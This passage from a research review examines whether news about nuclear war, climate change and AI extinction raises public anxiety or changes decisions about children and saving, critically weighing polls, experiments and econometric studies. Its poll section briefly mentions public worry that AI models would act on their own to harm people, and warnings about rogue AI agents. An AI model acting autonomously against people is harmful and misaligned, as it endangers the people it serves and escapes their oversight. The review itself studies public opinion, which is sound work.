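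The lack of change in opinion is informative because a large share of the public watched a long and very graphic film. But these were mostly opinions about the likelihood of war and about policy, and the film could have made viewers anxious without changing those opinions. Fear of war was also already high in late 1983, which left less room for it to grow.

The most detailed study of nuclear fear and news comes from Italy. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on high alert three days later. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later?*, surveyed 397 Italians in mid-March, mid-May and mid-July 2022. They also collected headlines about the war from 22 Italian news outlets in the 15 days before each survey.

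The number of headlines fell from 921 in March to 355 in May and 127 in July, and words expressing fear were about twice as common in March as in the later months. People's worry about a nuclear world war also fell, sharply between March and May and then more slowly, much as the fear words did. The perceived probability of such a war fell steadily across all three surveys, which Lauriola and colleagues compare with the steady decline in the amount of coverage.

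This match is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only three points in time, almost anything that declined that spring would fit. Official nuclear threats had also become much less intense by May, so the Italians may have calmed down because the danger had receded. Lauriola and colleagues say only that the coverage may have played a role. The date of the survey, together with sex, age and education, explained 8% of the variation in worry and 6% of the variation in perceived probability. Most of the variation came from stable differences between people.

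Comparing different descriptions of the same danger helps separate the effect of the news from the effect of the danger itself. Lauriola and colleagues cite a French study that did this during the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy, a fatal cattle disease that can infect people. Beef consumption fell after newspaper articles that used the name "mad cow", but not after articles that used medical terms. The wording of coverage can therefore probably affect behavior, at least when people can avoid the danger by buying a different food.

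### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Within days, Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the odds of extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios among the outlets that carried the estimate. If coverage of long-run risks has a large and immediate effect on public opinion, that effect should be visible in this case.

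Several polls followed. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In early October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covered an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said the *Politico* poll came "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", so readers could easily assume that the warnings caused the result.

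However, a poll taken only after an event can't show what the event changed, and alarm was already common. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, ending on 3 June, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In Britain, an earlier YouGov poll found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Few polls asked the same question in the same words before and after September. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI cover only a single point in time.

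The Quinnipiac University Poll is an exception. It has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The large rise in the share expecting more harm, 11 points in the year to March 2026, came before the September warnings, so they can't have caused it. Over the same period, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The polls can't show how much of the rise in expected harm came from personal experience, from worry about work or from earlier coverage of AI, including warnings of extinction.

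The figure then fell two points over six months that included some of the most prominent extinction warnings to date. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, but another 11-point rise is very unlikely.

But this question is about daily life, and someone could start to fear extinction in September while still expecting AI to help with everyday tasks. The question on human survival that produced the 73% would be a better measure, but that figure can't show a change without an earlier one to compare it with.

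YouGov reported growing concern in both *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings. These reports need not conflict with Quinnipiac's result, because people can come to see AI's risks as more serious without changing their minds about its effect on their daily lives. The 19-point rise in the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity is hard to tie to September, because the comparison starts in 2023 and YouGov had already reported growing concern during 2025.

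Even a clear jump that month would not isolate the effect of the coverage. The Quinnipiac University Poll mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which President Trump opposed. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Some Democrats may have become more worried because Trump opposed a slowdown, not because of anything they had read about extinction.

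The best evidence that the September warnings caused distress, rather than concern, is anecdotal. Molly Kinder, the mother who stopped dead on her way home from the school, told Shammas that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother", and she cleared her schedule. Her case shows that such warnings can badly upset someone who already knows the subject well, but not how many others felt the same or how long the feeling lasted.

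### Experiments with headlines and news bulletins

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant.

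The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. When the third experiment used a 1-to-10 scale, the effect was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects among 69 tests.

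The capability rating also doesn't quite measure perceived probability. People rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone who believes that AI could kill everybody but almost certainly won't might still give a high answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about impact and about likelihood within ten years. But they describe only the effects on capability as consistent, so the evidence that headlines raise the perceived probability of extinction is weaker than the abstract suggests.

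Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the Distraction Argument. They found no consistent evidence that extinction headlines made people less concerned about present harms. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction.

These results do not measure anxiety. The second experiment included a question about feelings toward AI, but the article gives no result for it, and the researchers did not use an anxiety scale. The University of Zurich wrote in a press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the texts about existential threats "amplified fears". But the experiments found a small rise in how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe, and people can change that judgement without becoming more anxious.

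Experiments on ordinary news have measured anxiety directly. Wendy Johnston and Graham Davey (1997) showed 30 people a 14-minute television bulletin edited to be positive, neutral or negative. Those who saw the negative version became sadder and more anxious, and then dwelt more on the worst possible outcomes of a personal worry. Attila Szabo and Katey Hopkinson (2007) found that students' anxiety rose after they watched 15 minutes of news. It returned to its earlier level in students who did a relaxation exercise afterwards, but not in those who sat through a lecture of the same length.

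The news can make people anxious, at least for 15 minutes, but the samples were small and the bulletins covered crime, accidents and similar events. To test whether a story about extinction has the same effect, researchers would have to combine the anxiety questions from these experiments with the headlines from Hoes and Gilardi's experiment.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 exposed people to far more than five headlines. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and a short question session followed. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

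The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates how much people moved. Kestin and Soares had people choose from seven ranges and treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only stay at 50% or jump to another midpoint. It jumped to 70% when enough people near the middle moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The apparent reversal among self-described experts, 20% of whom lowered their estimates, was due to two people out of ten.

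The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be easier to persuade than most, or their estimates may have had less room to rise because they were already high. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the estimates would have changed after an hour's discussion of AI that left out extinction.

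*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read either one of three texts about the dangers of advanced technology or a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Comparing the warning groups with the *WIRED* group separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of simply thinking about AI for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi could not separate these effects because their control group saw no headlines.

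In the Harvard survey, the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among newcomers. This bears on how accurately people pass on what they hear, because Geoffrey Hinton called these probabilities a wild guess. If other audiences react in the same way, coverage may increase people's certainty about a risk as well as their estimate of it. Kestin and Soares also did not ask whether people felt anxious afterwards.

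### Risks to society and risks to oneself

In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that media reports change people's views of how serious a danger is for society more than their views of the danger to themselves. This makes sense because people have other evidence about their own risk. A newspaper reader may conclude that burglary is rising across the country but judge her own chances of being burgled by what has happened on her street.

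In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans said AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, commented that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out. The two views are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of those who thought their own job was safe.

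Personal worry did rise, despite the gap. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share concerned about their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Personal worry grew faster in relative terms, by over 40% compared with 25%. The two worries can also overlap. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

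Many people seem to believe in the danger of extinction by AI without treating it as their own problem, even though the gap between perceived risk to society and to oneself should disappear when the risk is that everyone dies. In Jain's June poll, 25% of voters thought extinction by AI likely but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some of them may think that no government could prevent it, or may have a more urgent problem, such as the rent. Others probably called it "likely" without believing it very firmly.

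Tests of campaign messages show the same pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group, while AI's risks to jobs and to children were the most mobilising. It attributes the weak response partly to people's avoidance of thoughts about death. If so, a reader might put a story about extinction out of her mind because it frightens her, and a message test would miss her fear. However, avoidance is hard to distinguish from indifference in a survey, and indifference is the simpler explanation.

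Polls about humanity's future are therefore a poor guide to how anxious coverage makes people. An article could change what a reader says about humanity's future without changing how she feels about her own.

### The case for small effects

Reviews of the wider research suggest that the media have a modest effect on how people perceive risk. In *Risk perception and the media* (2000), Anders af Wåhlberg and Lennart Sjöberg concluded that the effect is weaker than most people assume, and that it influences judgements about risk in general more than people's judgements about their own risk.

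Studies of television have had similar results. In the 1970s, George Gerbner and colleagues argued that heavy viewers gradually come to see the real world as more like the much more violent world on television, a process they called cultivation. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021) combined five decades of cultivation studies and found an average correlation of about 0.11 between viewing and the beliefs the theory predicts. With a correlation of that size, about 53% of people who watch more than the median would hold those beliefs more strongly than the median person, compared with 47% of those who watch less. Even this may overstate television's influence, since fearful people may stay at home and watch more of it.

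The most famous example of a media panic is largely a myth. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, partly in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. The next day's newspapers reported terror across the country, and in 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that at least a million listeners had been frightened. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow (2013) re-examined the evidence and found little sign of mass panic. A ratings service had telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% said they were listening to the programme. Some listeners were frightened, but the story of a national panic came mostly from newspapers, which had been losing advertising to radio and so had a motive to portray it as dangerous.

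The small effects found in experiments are not conclusive, however. By early 2024, most participants in Hoes and Gilardi's control group had probably already seen warnings about AI and extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, rather than the effect of having heard of the danger at all. Seeing such headlines every week for years might change people much more if the effects build up, or hardly any further if people get used to them.

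Averages can also hide a few strong reactions. An average rise of 0.25 points on a five-point scale might mean that everyone became slightly more concerned, or that one person in 16 went from 1 to 5 and the rest did not change. The complaint that coverage damages people's lives is much more plausible in the second case. Studies could report how many people's ratings changed a lot, as Kestin and Soares partly did by counting how many rose, fell or stayed the same.

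Very little is known about how long the effects last. Students in Szabo and Hopkinson's experiment were still more anxious than before at the end of a 15-minute lecture. Americans who had watched the most coverage of the Boston bombing had more symptoms six months later, but the coverage may not have caused them. In Italy, worry about nuclear war fell considerably within two months, as both the coverage and the threats subsided. Nobody appears to have measured how long the effects of stories about extinction by AI last, though researchers would only need to ask the same people the same questions again a month later.

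## Fear of the future and having children

The decision people most often connect with fear of the future is whether to have children, and most research on it concerns climate change. Surveys on the subject measure four different things: hesitation about having children, how many children people intend to have, the reasons they give for not wanting any, and whether they eventually have them. These can differ for the same person. A woman who hesitates at 24 because of climate change might still intend to have two children. If she intends to have none, she might give climate change as her reason even though she never much wanted to be a mother. Whatever she said at 24, she might have a daughter by 33. The third premise, that beliefs and feelings change decisions, is ultimately about births, which researchers have studied much less than the other three measures.

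### Hesitation and the reasons people give

The most quoted figure comes from a ten-country survey of young people, in which Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) asked whether climate change made respondents think "I am hesitant to have children". Of the respondents, 39.1% answered yes, 57.0% answered no, and the rest preferred not to say. A yes could mean anything from a passing doubt to a firm decision. Respondents were on average under 21, so many had no need to decide for years. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can inflate agreement, though they think the "prefer not to say" option reduced the problem.

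Countries with more fear of the future did not consistently have more hesitation about having children. Finns were the least likely of the ten nationalities to call the future frightening (56%), but 42% were hesitant about having children, above the average. In Portugal, 81% found the future frightening and 37% were hesitant, compared with 70% and 23% in Nigeria. National averages can't show why any individual hesitated, but each country's attitudes to parenthood probably affected the answers a good deal.

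Surveys that ask people why they have few or no children can be hard to interpret. In a 2018 *New York Times* survey, 33% of people who had, or expected to have, fewer children than they considered ideal chose worry about climate change as a reason. They could choose several reasons, and 64% chose the cost of child care. Davis, Arnocky and Stroink (2019) mistakenly cite the 33% as the share of child-free Americans who chose worry about climate change as a reason for staying child-free. The figure could include a mother of two who wanted three and for whom climate change was a minor consideration.

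Pew Research Center's results show how much answers depend on the way a question is asked. In 2021, Pew asked childless Americans under 50 who did not expect to have children for their reasons. Most simply didn't want any. Among those with some other reason, 5% mentioned the environment, or about 2% of the whole group. In 2024, Pew gave a similar group a list of possible reasons, and 26% called concern about the environment a major reason. The thirteenfold rise is much more likely to come from the list than from a change in opinion, though opinion may also have shifted in those three years.

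People may also give climate change as a reason for postponing children when it had little influence on their decision. Kekil, Gokyildiz Surucu and colleagues (2026), in *The association between women's climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts*, questioned 365 women at a family planning clinic in southern Turkey, and 36.4% said they had postponed pregnancy because of climate change. If climate change had led so many to postpone, the women with the most climate anxiety should have been much keener to avoid pregnancy. The correlation was only 0.20, so climate anxiety accounted for about 4% of the variation in that wish. The researchers had excluded women who planned to conceive within three months, which may have weakened the correlation. Most of the women (62%) did not follow news about climate change, and two-thirds had incomes that did not cover their expenses.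 Some may have postponed for lack of money and then agreed with a reason listed in the questionnaire.

### Fear for the child and concern about emissions

Climate change gives people two reasons to avoid having children. They may fear that a child would suffer in a damaged world, or they may not want to add another person's emissions to the damage. Only the first is fear of the future, since someone who expects her child to live comfortably could still decide against having one because of the emissions. One estimate is that each child adds about 9,400 tons of carbon dioxide to an American woman's "carbon legacy", which includes the emissions of later descendants. That is nearly six times her lifetime emissions.

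Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and Kit Ling Leong (2020) surveyed 607 Americans aged 27 to 45 and found that 59.8% were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having children, while 96.5% were very or extremely concerned about how their existing or future children would fare in a changed climate. The respondents had volunteered for a survey aimed at people who already took climate change into account when thinking about children, so the 96.5% figure doesn't show how common the fear is among Americans in general. Among people who connect climate change with having children, however, fear for the child seems more widespread than concern about emissions.

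Both reasons can also come up in the same set of interviews. Smith, Sales and colleagues (2023), in *Pregnancy intentions of young women in Canada in the era of climate*, interviewed seven women aged 18 to 25 who had responded to social media advertisements. Two said they would not have children because of climate change alone. One of them spoke of "the dire future that I'm predicting", but added that she might change her mind if governments worldwide enacted and enforced new climate policies. Another woman's doubts were partly about how much Canadians consume compared with people in poorer countries. Most of the seven also talked about practical matters such as finding a supportive partner and having enough money. Two definitely wanted children, including one whose partner studied sustainability and had told her that having them was "not the best idea".

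Larger surveys can measure each reason separately. *Are climate change concerns related to fertility intentions and for whom?* uses data from about 6,000 young adults in five European countries, surveyed in November 2022. Of those aged 18 to 24, 39.6% were classed as wanting no children because of what climate change would do to a child, compared with 28.8% of those aged 25 to 29. The older group was also much more likely to want children (47.3% compared with 26.1%). The younger group may change their minds as they age, or they may belong to a more worried generation. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but if the first is right, the answers of 20-year-olds are a poor forecast of births.

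### Climate anxiety and intentions

Comparing anxious people with calmer ones avoids relying on the reasons they give for their plans. *The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions among people* (Aran, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2021 survey of 441 childless people aged 16 to 44 in British Columbia. About a third planned to have children, a third were unsure and a third planned not to. On Clayton and Karazsia's 1-to-5 climate-anxiety scale, those who planned to have children averaged 1.79, those who were unsure 2.17, and those who planned not to 2.23.

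After adjusting for age, income, education, general distress and other differences, the researchers found that each extra point of climate anxiety multiplied the odds of planning no children rather than some by 1.64, with a plausible range of 1.13 to 2.37. For example, if one person had a 50% chance of planning no children, a similar person who scored one point higher would have about a 62% chance. The researchers recruited respondents through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and people who answer an advertisement about climate distress may not be typical.

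People without plans for children were more liberal on average, and so were people with more climate anxiety. Aran and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the link between anxiety and intentions to have children ran through political orientation. Their calculation assumes that climate anxiety makes people more liberal, which in turn makes them less inclined to have children. For many people, though, political views probably shape both their feelings about the climate and their ideas about family. If so, this quarter of the link isn't an effect of anxiety.

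Results elsewhere are mixed, and the Population Council says the same of studies with representative samples. In European data from 2011, people who were more concerned about climate change intended to have more children, but studies of Canadian students and Polish adults found that the more concerned wanted fewer. These findings don't rule out an effect on some people, but a strong and universal effect would be hard to reconcile with the European result.

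### What happens to births

Intentions are a useful but imperfect guide to births. Arnaud Régnier-Loilier and Daniele Vignoli found that 62% of Italians who definitely intended to have a child within three years had one. Many of the others presumably postponed, separated or had trouble conceiving.

The best-known evidence on actual births comes from a British study, *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024), which had preliminary results released in 2022. The researchers took 1,972 people from a national household panel who had no children when they answered questions about the environment between 2012 and 2014, and checked who had a child over the next six years or so. Someone entirely unconcerned about environmental behaviour was just over 50% more likely to have a child than a deeply committed environmentalist. For example,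 if 20 in 100 committed environmentalists had a child, a little over 30 in 100 unconcerned people would.

That is a large difference, but it compares two extremes and mainly reflects a green lifestyle rather than fear. The researchers relied chiefly on habits such as switching off lights, taking one's own shopping bag and flying less. A person may do all of these without being afraid, and such habits fit concern about emissions at least as well as they fit fear. The researchers also adjusted for people's optimism about the future, mental health, income and marital status. General gloom is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although people can be cheerful about their own lives and still fear for the climate.

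Values are another possible explanation. As Powdthavee and colleagues point out, people who care less about material success and more about independence may both live more greenly and want fewer children. Some women may also have only postponed having children. The women in the sample were 27 on average at the start, so some who had no child within six years may have had one later, and a panel that ended there would miss those births.

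Becoming a parent may also change how much a person worries about the environment. *Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) examines both this effect and the effect of worry on having children, using a German panel that has recorded environmental concern since 1984. The British researchers largely avoided the problem of reverse causation by starting with childless people.

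*Swedes worry about the environmental consequences of childbearing*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, reports that many Swedes worry about the environmental impact of having children and about the conditions those children will face. But the researchers found no clear connection between these concerns and people's decisions to have children. Together, the British and Swedish results make it plausible that committed environmentalists have fewer children, but they don't establish that fear of the future is the reason.

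### Experiments with news about the future

Most of these studies leave out the media, but a survey experiment can test how coverage affects people's intentions to have children. Guetto, Bazzani and Vignoli (2020), in *Narratives of the future shape fertility in uncertain times*, ran one with 3,934 Italians during the first Covid-19 lockdown. Each person saw one of five versions of a mock news bulletin in which leading experts predicted when life would return to normal. The predicted wait ranged from three months to more than two years. Before and after the bulletin, people rated their intention to have a child in the next three years from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely yes").

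The bleakest version lowered intentions by about 0.6 points compared with the three-month version. The average intention during the lockdown was 3.2. About 41% of the sample had answered 0 both for January and for the time of the interview, so their answers could not go any lower. If the version made no difference to their answers, the difference among the rest was about one point.

The effect on births would be much smaller than the scale might suggest. Suppose the chance of having a child within three years rises evenly from zero for people who answer 0 to Régnier-Loilier and Vignoli's 62% for those who answer 10. A fall of 0.6 points would mean about four fewer births per 100 people over three years, if the effect lasted. But Guetto and colleagues told participants straight afterwards that the bulletin was invented, so they could not test whether the effect would last.

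It is also unclear how much of the 0.6-point difference came from bad news, because every participant saw a bulletin and there was no comparison group without one. Part of the difference probably came from good news raising intentions. The gap between the bleakest and the most hopeful version was largest, at 0.92 points, among people who had already expected the disruption in Italy to last more than two years. The bleakest bulletin mostly matched what they already believed, whereas a return to normal within three months would have been much better than they expected.

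A laboratory experiment in Florence and Oslo just before the pandemic did include a group that read nothing. The other participants read mock newspaper articles that predicted either rising unemployment and insecure jobs or the reverse. On the same 0-to-10 scale, intentions to have a child in Italy averaged 4.9 among those who read nothing, 4.2 among those who read the gloomy article and 6.9 among those who read the hopeful one. In Norway the averages were 4.5, 3.3 and 5.2, so the gloomy article had a larger effect there than the hopeful one.

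These effects are large partly because of how the researchers asked the question. In Florence and Oslo, they told participants to imagine themselves in the future the article described. Guetto and colleagues asked participants about their intentions given the predicted duration. Participants were therefore reporting what they would want if the prediction came true, whether or not they believed it, whereas newspaper readers can reject a forecast or soon forget it.

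Neither experiment concerned a long-run risk. In *Climate change and fertility desires*, Bisi, Sturm and Van Bavel (2024) ran what they believe was the first such experiment on climate change, with 431 university students from Belgium and Italy. One group read a pessimistic text about warming of at least 2°C, another read a more hopeful text about growing awareness and new policies, and a third read nothing. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they wanted to have biological children at some point in life. This measure is vaguer than an intention to have children in the next three years, but it suits students better. The table gives the average ratings.

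| Text | Belgian students | Italian students |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| None | 4.51 | 4.69 |
| Pessimistic | 4.21 | 3.65 |

Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as the Belgian ones about 40% of the time, compared with about 2% for the Italian ones. The Ital ­ians' fall of roughly one point after the pessimistic text is substantial, but only 43 of those who read it rated their desire for children. The students had also chosen to take part in a survey they knew was about climate change and having children. All of them had answered questions about the climate beforehand, which might have affected even those who read nothing.

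Even the optimistic text seemed to lower Italian students' desire for children. It opened with the same account as the pessimistic text of heatwaves, damaged ecosystems and threats to health, so it may have reminded students of the danger more than it reassured them. If that result holds up, adding a hopeful ending to an alarming article might do little to protect readers' plans to have children.

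Among the Belgian students, the pessimistic text reduced strong desires for children mainly in those who felt at least moderately responsible for reducing climate change. Concern about emissions may therefore have contributed to the fall, although people who feel responsible probably also worry more about the future.

### Compared with money, housing and partnership

In the Italian lockdown survey, people who felt most insecure about their own work had lowered their intentions to have children by about half a point more than those who felt most secure. That is close to the effect of the bleakest news bulletin on the same scale. Losing a job during the lockdown had no detectable effect on intentions, perhaps because people had been out of work for only a few weeks.

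Housing affects births as well as intentions. Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney (2014) compared American cities and estimated that a $10,000 rise in house prices lowered births by 2.4% among people who did not own a home and raised them by 5% among owners. Prices often rise by several times that amount over a few years, which could matter a good deal to a couple who rent. Having a partner probably matters even more. In the United States, married women's birth rate is roughly double that of unmarried women, though some couples marry because they want children.

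People who worry about the climate also seem to give these practical matters priority. In a study of young, educated and climate-concerned Chinese people, which Powdthavee and colleagues cite, participants worried considerably about how future children would live in a changed climate. But they ranked climate change far below considerations such as family income when thinking about whether to have children.

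Recent American figures also fit practical obstacles better than fear of a distant catastrophe. International Business Times' *Over 7 in 10 American Gen Zs Say It's A Bad Time* (2026) reports that births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell by 1% in 2025 to a record low. The rate fell by 6% among women aged 20 to 24 and by 4% among those aged 25 to 29, but rose by 3% among those aged 30 to 34. Much of the decline looks like postponement. Waiting five years can help a couple save for a home, but it doesn't make the world of 2070 safer for their child. Some may be waiting to see whether the outlook improves, though, as one of the Canadian women suggested she might.

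### Nuclear war and AI

National birth rates can prove little about whether fear of nuclear war affects decisions to have children. At 1960's birth rates, an American woman would have had about 3.7 children over her lifetime, even though schoolchildren were practising for nuclear attacks. The 1980s fit the third premise better. The rate rose from about 1.8 children per woman in 1983 to 2.0 in 1989, while the share of Americans who thought a world war fairly likely fell sharply. But the economy also recovered during those years, so the rise may have had nothing to do with fear of war.

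Surveys from the period don't settle the matter. In an early questionnaire, William Beardslee and John Mack asked students whether nuclear weapons had affected their plans for marriage, children or the future in general. A student who answered yes might have been thinking of any of the three.

None of the studies of intentions or births described here measured fear of AI, so they can't estimate its effect on childbearing. In an October 2026 poll reported by International Business Times, 71% of American adults in Generation Z said the economic environment was bad for having a child. Some may have been thinking of AI taking their jobs, but the question was about the economy, and 70% of millennials gave the same answer.

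The climate results may not carry over to AI either. Having no children reduces a person's emissions, but it does nothing to make advanced AI safer. If people who fear AI had fewer children, fear for the child would therefore be a more likely explanation than it is for the British environmentalists. Worry about jobs could still account for some of the difference. Researchers could test this by asking childless members of an existing household panel separately about extinction and employment, then recording who later has children.

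## Fear of the future, saving, study and work

Saving is easier to study than childbearing because people decide how much to save every month and governments record the totals. In the 1980s, economists used those records to test whether fear of nuclear war reduced saving. They concluded that it did, and they estimated very large effects.

### Why a shorter future should lower saving

Saving is worth less to people who may not live to spend the money, so a person who comes to expect a catastrophe has a reason to spend more now and save less. She still has a reason to save something, because she will need the money if the catastrophe doesn't come. How much less she should save depends a great deal on the yearly risk. The same reasoning applies to a long degree, which takes several years to complete and brings its benefits over decades.

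Expecting a catastrophe gives someone less reason to save only if it would kill her or make her savings worthless. Someone who expects AI to take her job but not to kill her has a reason to save more. A study that measures only whether people fear the future may find no effect on saving because these two opposite effects cancel out.

### The Doomsday Clock and American saving

Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, proposed that the nuclear threat had lowered American saving since the Second World War. He measured fear from the 1940s onwards using the Doomsday Clock, an image in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The magazine's editors move the clock's hands towards midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. Slemrod added each of four measures based on the clock to a standard economic equation for saving. With each measure,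 private saving was considerably lower when the threat was greater. Slemrod's *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) also used an index of how much the press wrote about nuclear war, and found a similar result.

The press index comes close to testing the complaint about coverage directly because it links what newspapers print to what people do. But newspapers write more about nuclear war when tensions between the superpowers rise, so people might have been reacting to the tensions rather than to the coverage.

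The Doomsday Clock is a doubtful measure of public fear. Its editors left it at seven minutes to midnight even during the Cuban missile crisis. They moved it only ten times between 1947 and 1981, and with so few changes to compare with saving, anything else that changed in the same years could explain the result. Between 1974 and 1981, for example, the hands moved from nine minutes to four, but Americans also went through two recessions and very high inflation. Slemrod did not consider his tests conclusive.

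Later events do not fit the hypothesis well. In 1991, after the Cold War, the editors moved the clock back to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been. By 2000, Americans' personal saving rate had fallen by roughly half. The stock market boom probably accounts for much of that fall, since people whose shares are rising feel less need to save. But if the boom had so large an effect, similar forces could also have produced the earlier correlation.

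### Twenty countries compared

Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared countries instead of years. Gallup's affiliates had asked people around the world to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 to 10. Slemrod took the share of people with an opinion who answered 5 or higher and compared it with net private saving (household and company saving after allowing for worn-out buildings and equipment). He had both figures for 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table shows eight of them, with averages for 1981–84.

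| Country | Saw at least an even chance of world war | Net private saving rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Spain | 48.7% | 10.4% |
| France | 42.2% | 9.8% |
| Japan | 38.0% | 19.3% |
| West Germany | 33.8% | 11.7% |
| United Kingdom | 31.7% | 11.4% |
| Sweden | 30.3% | 9.5% |
| Italy | 28.4% | 19.5% |

Slemrod found that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people expecting war was associated with a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower, after adjusting for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and the share of older men still working.

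It is hard to believe that fear of war has an effect this large. If ten more people in every 100 came to expect war, and they had average incomes and nobody else changed their behaviour, each of the ten would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower the country's saving rate by 4.1 points. The average country in the sample saved about 15%, so these people would have to go from saving 15% of their income to spending 26% more than they earn, every year. The effect is less implausible if fear also rises among people who still think war unlikely, but they too would have to react strongly.

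The 1980s provide another test of Slemrod's estimate. The share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989, which by that estimate should have raised private saving by about nine points. But the personal saving rate was lower in 1989 than in 1983. Other factors may have reduced saving, but their effect would have had to be very large to hide a nine-point rise.

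The estimate also depends on how much weight each country gets. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight, reasoning that their averages vary less by chance. When he weighted all 20 equally, the effect shrank to 2.2 points, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Leaving out the United States, the most fearful country and one of the lowest savers, made the estimate slightly larger, so the effect did not depend on that country.

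Twenty countries are too few to rule out many other explanations. For instance, Italian and Japanese banks usually required much larger deposits from home buyers than American banks did, so families had to save for longer. Slemrod's equation did not include deposit size. Before he added fear of war, none of the factors in the equation had a statistically significant effect, although some had mattered in earlier research. Because the equation explained saving so poorly, it is a weak basis for attributing the remaining differences to fear.

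Slemrod pointed out that Japan combined exceptionally high saving with little fear, since only 15% of Japanese respondents in 1986 saw at least an even chance of world war. But for the years he analysed, the Japanese figure was 38%, above the 20-country average. Part of the gap between the two figures may be due to leaving out people with no opinion, which raises the percentage. Some countries may also have had more people who chose 5 because they had no idea.

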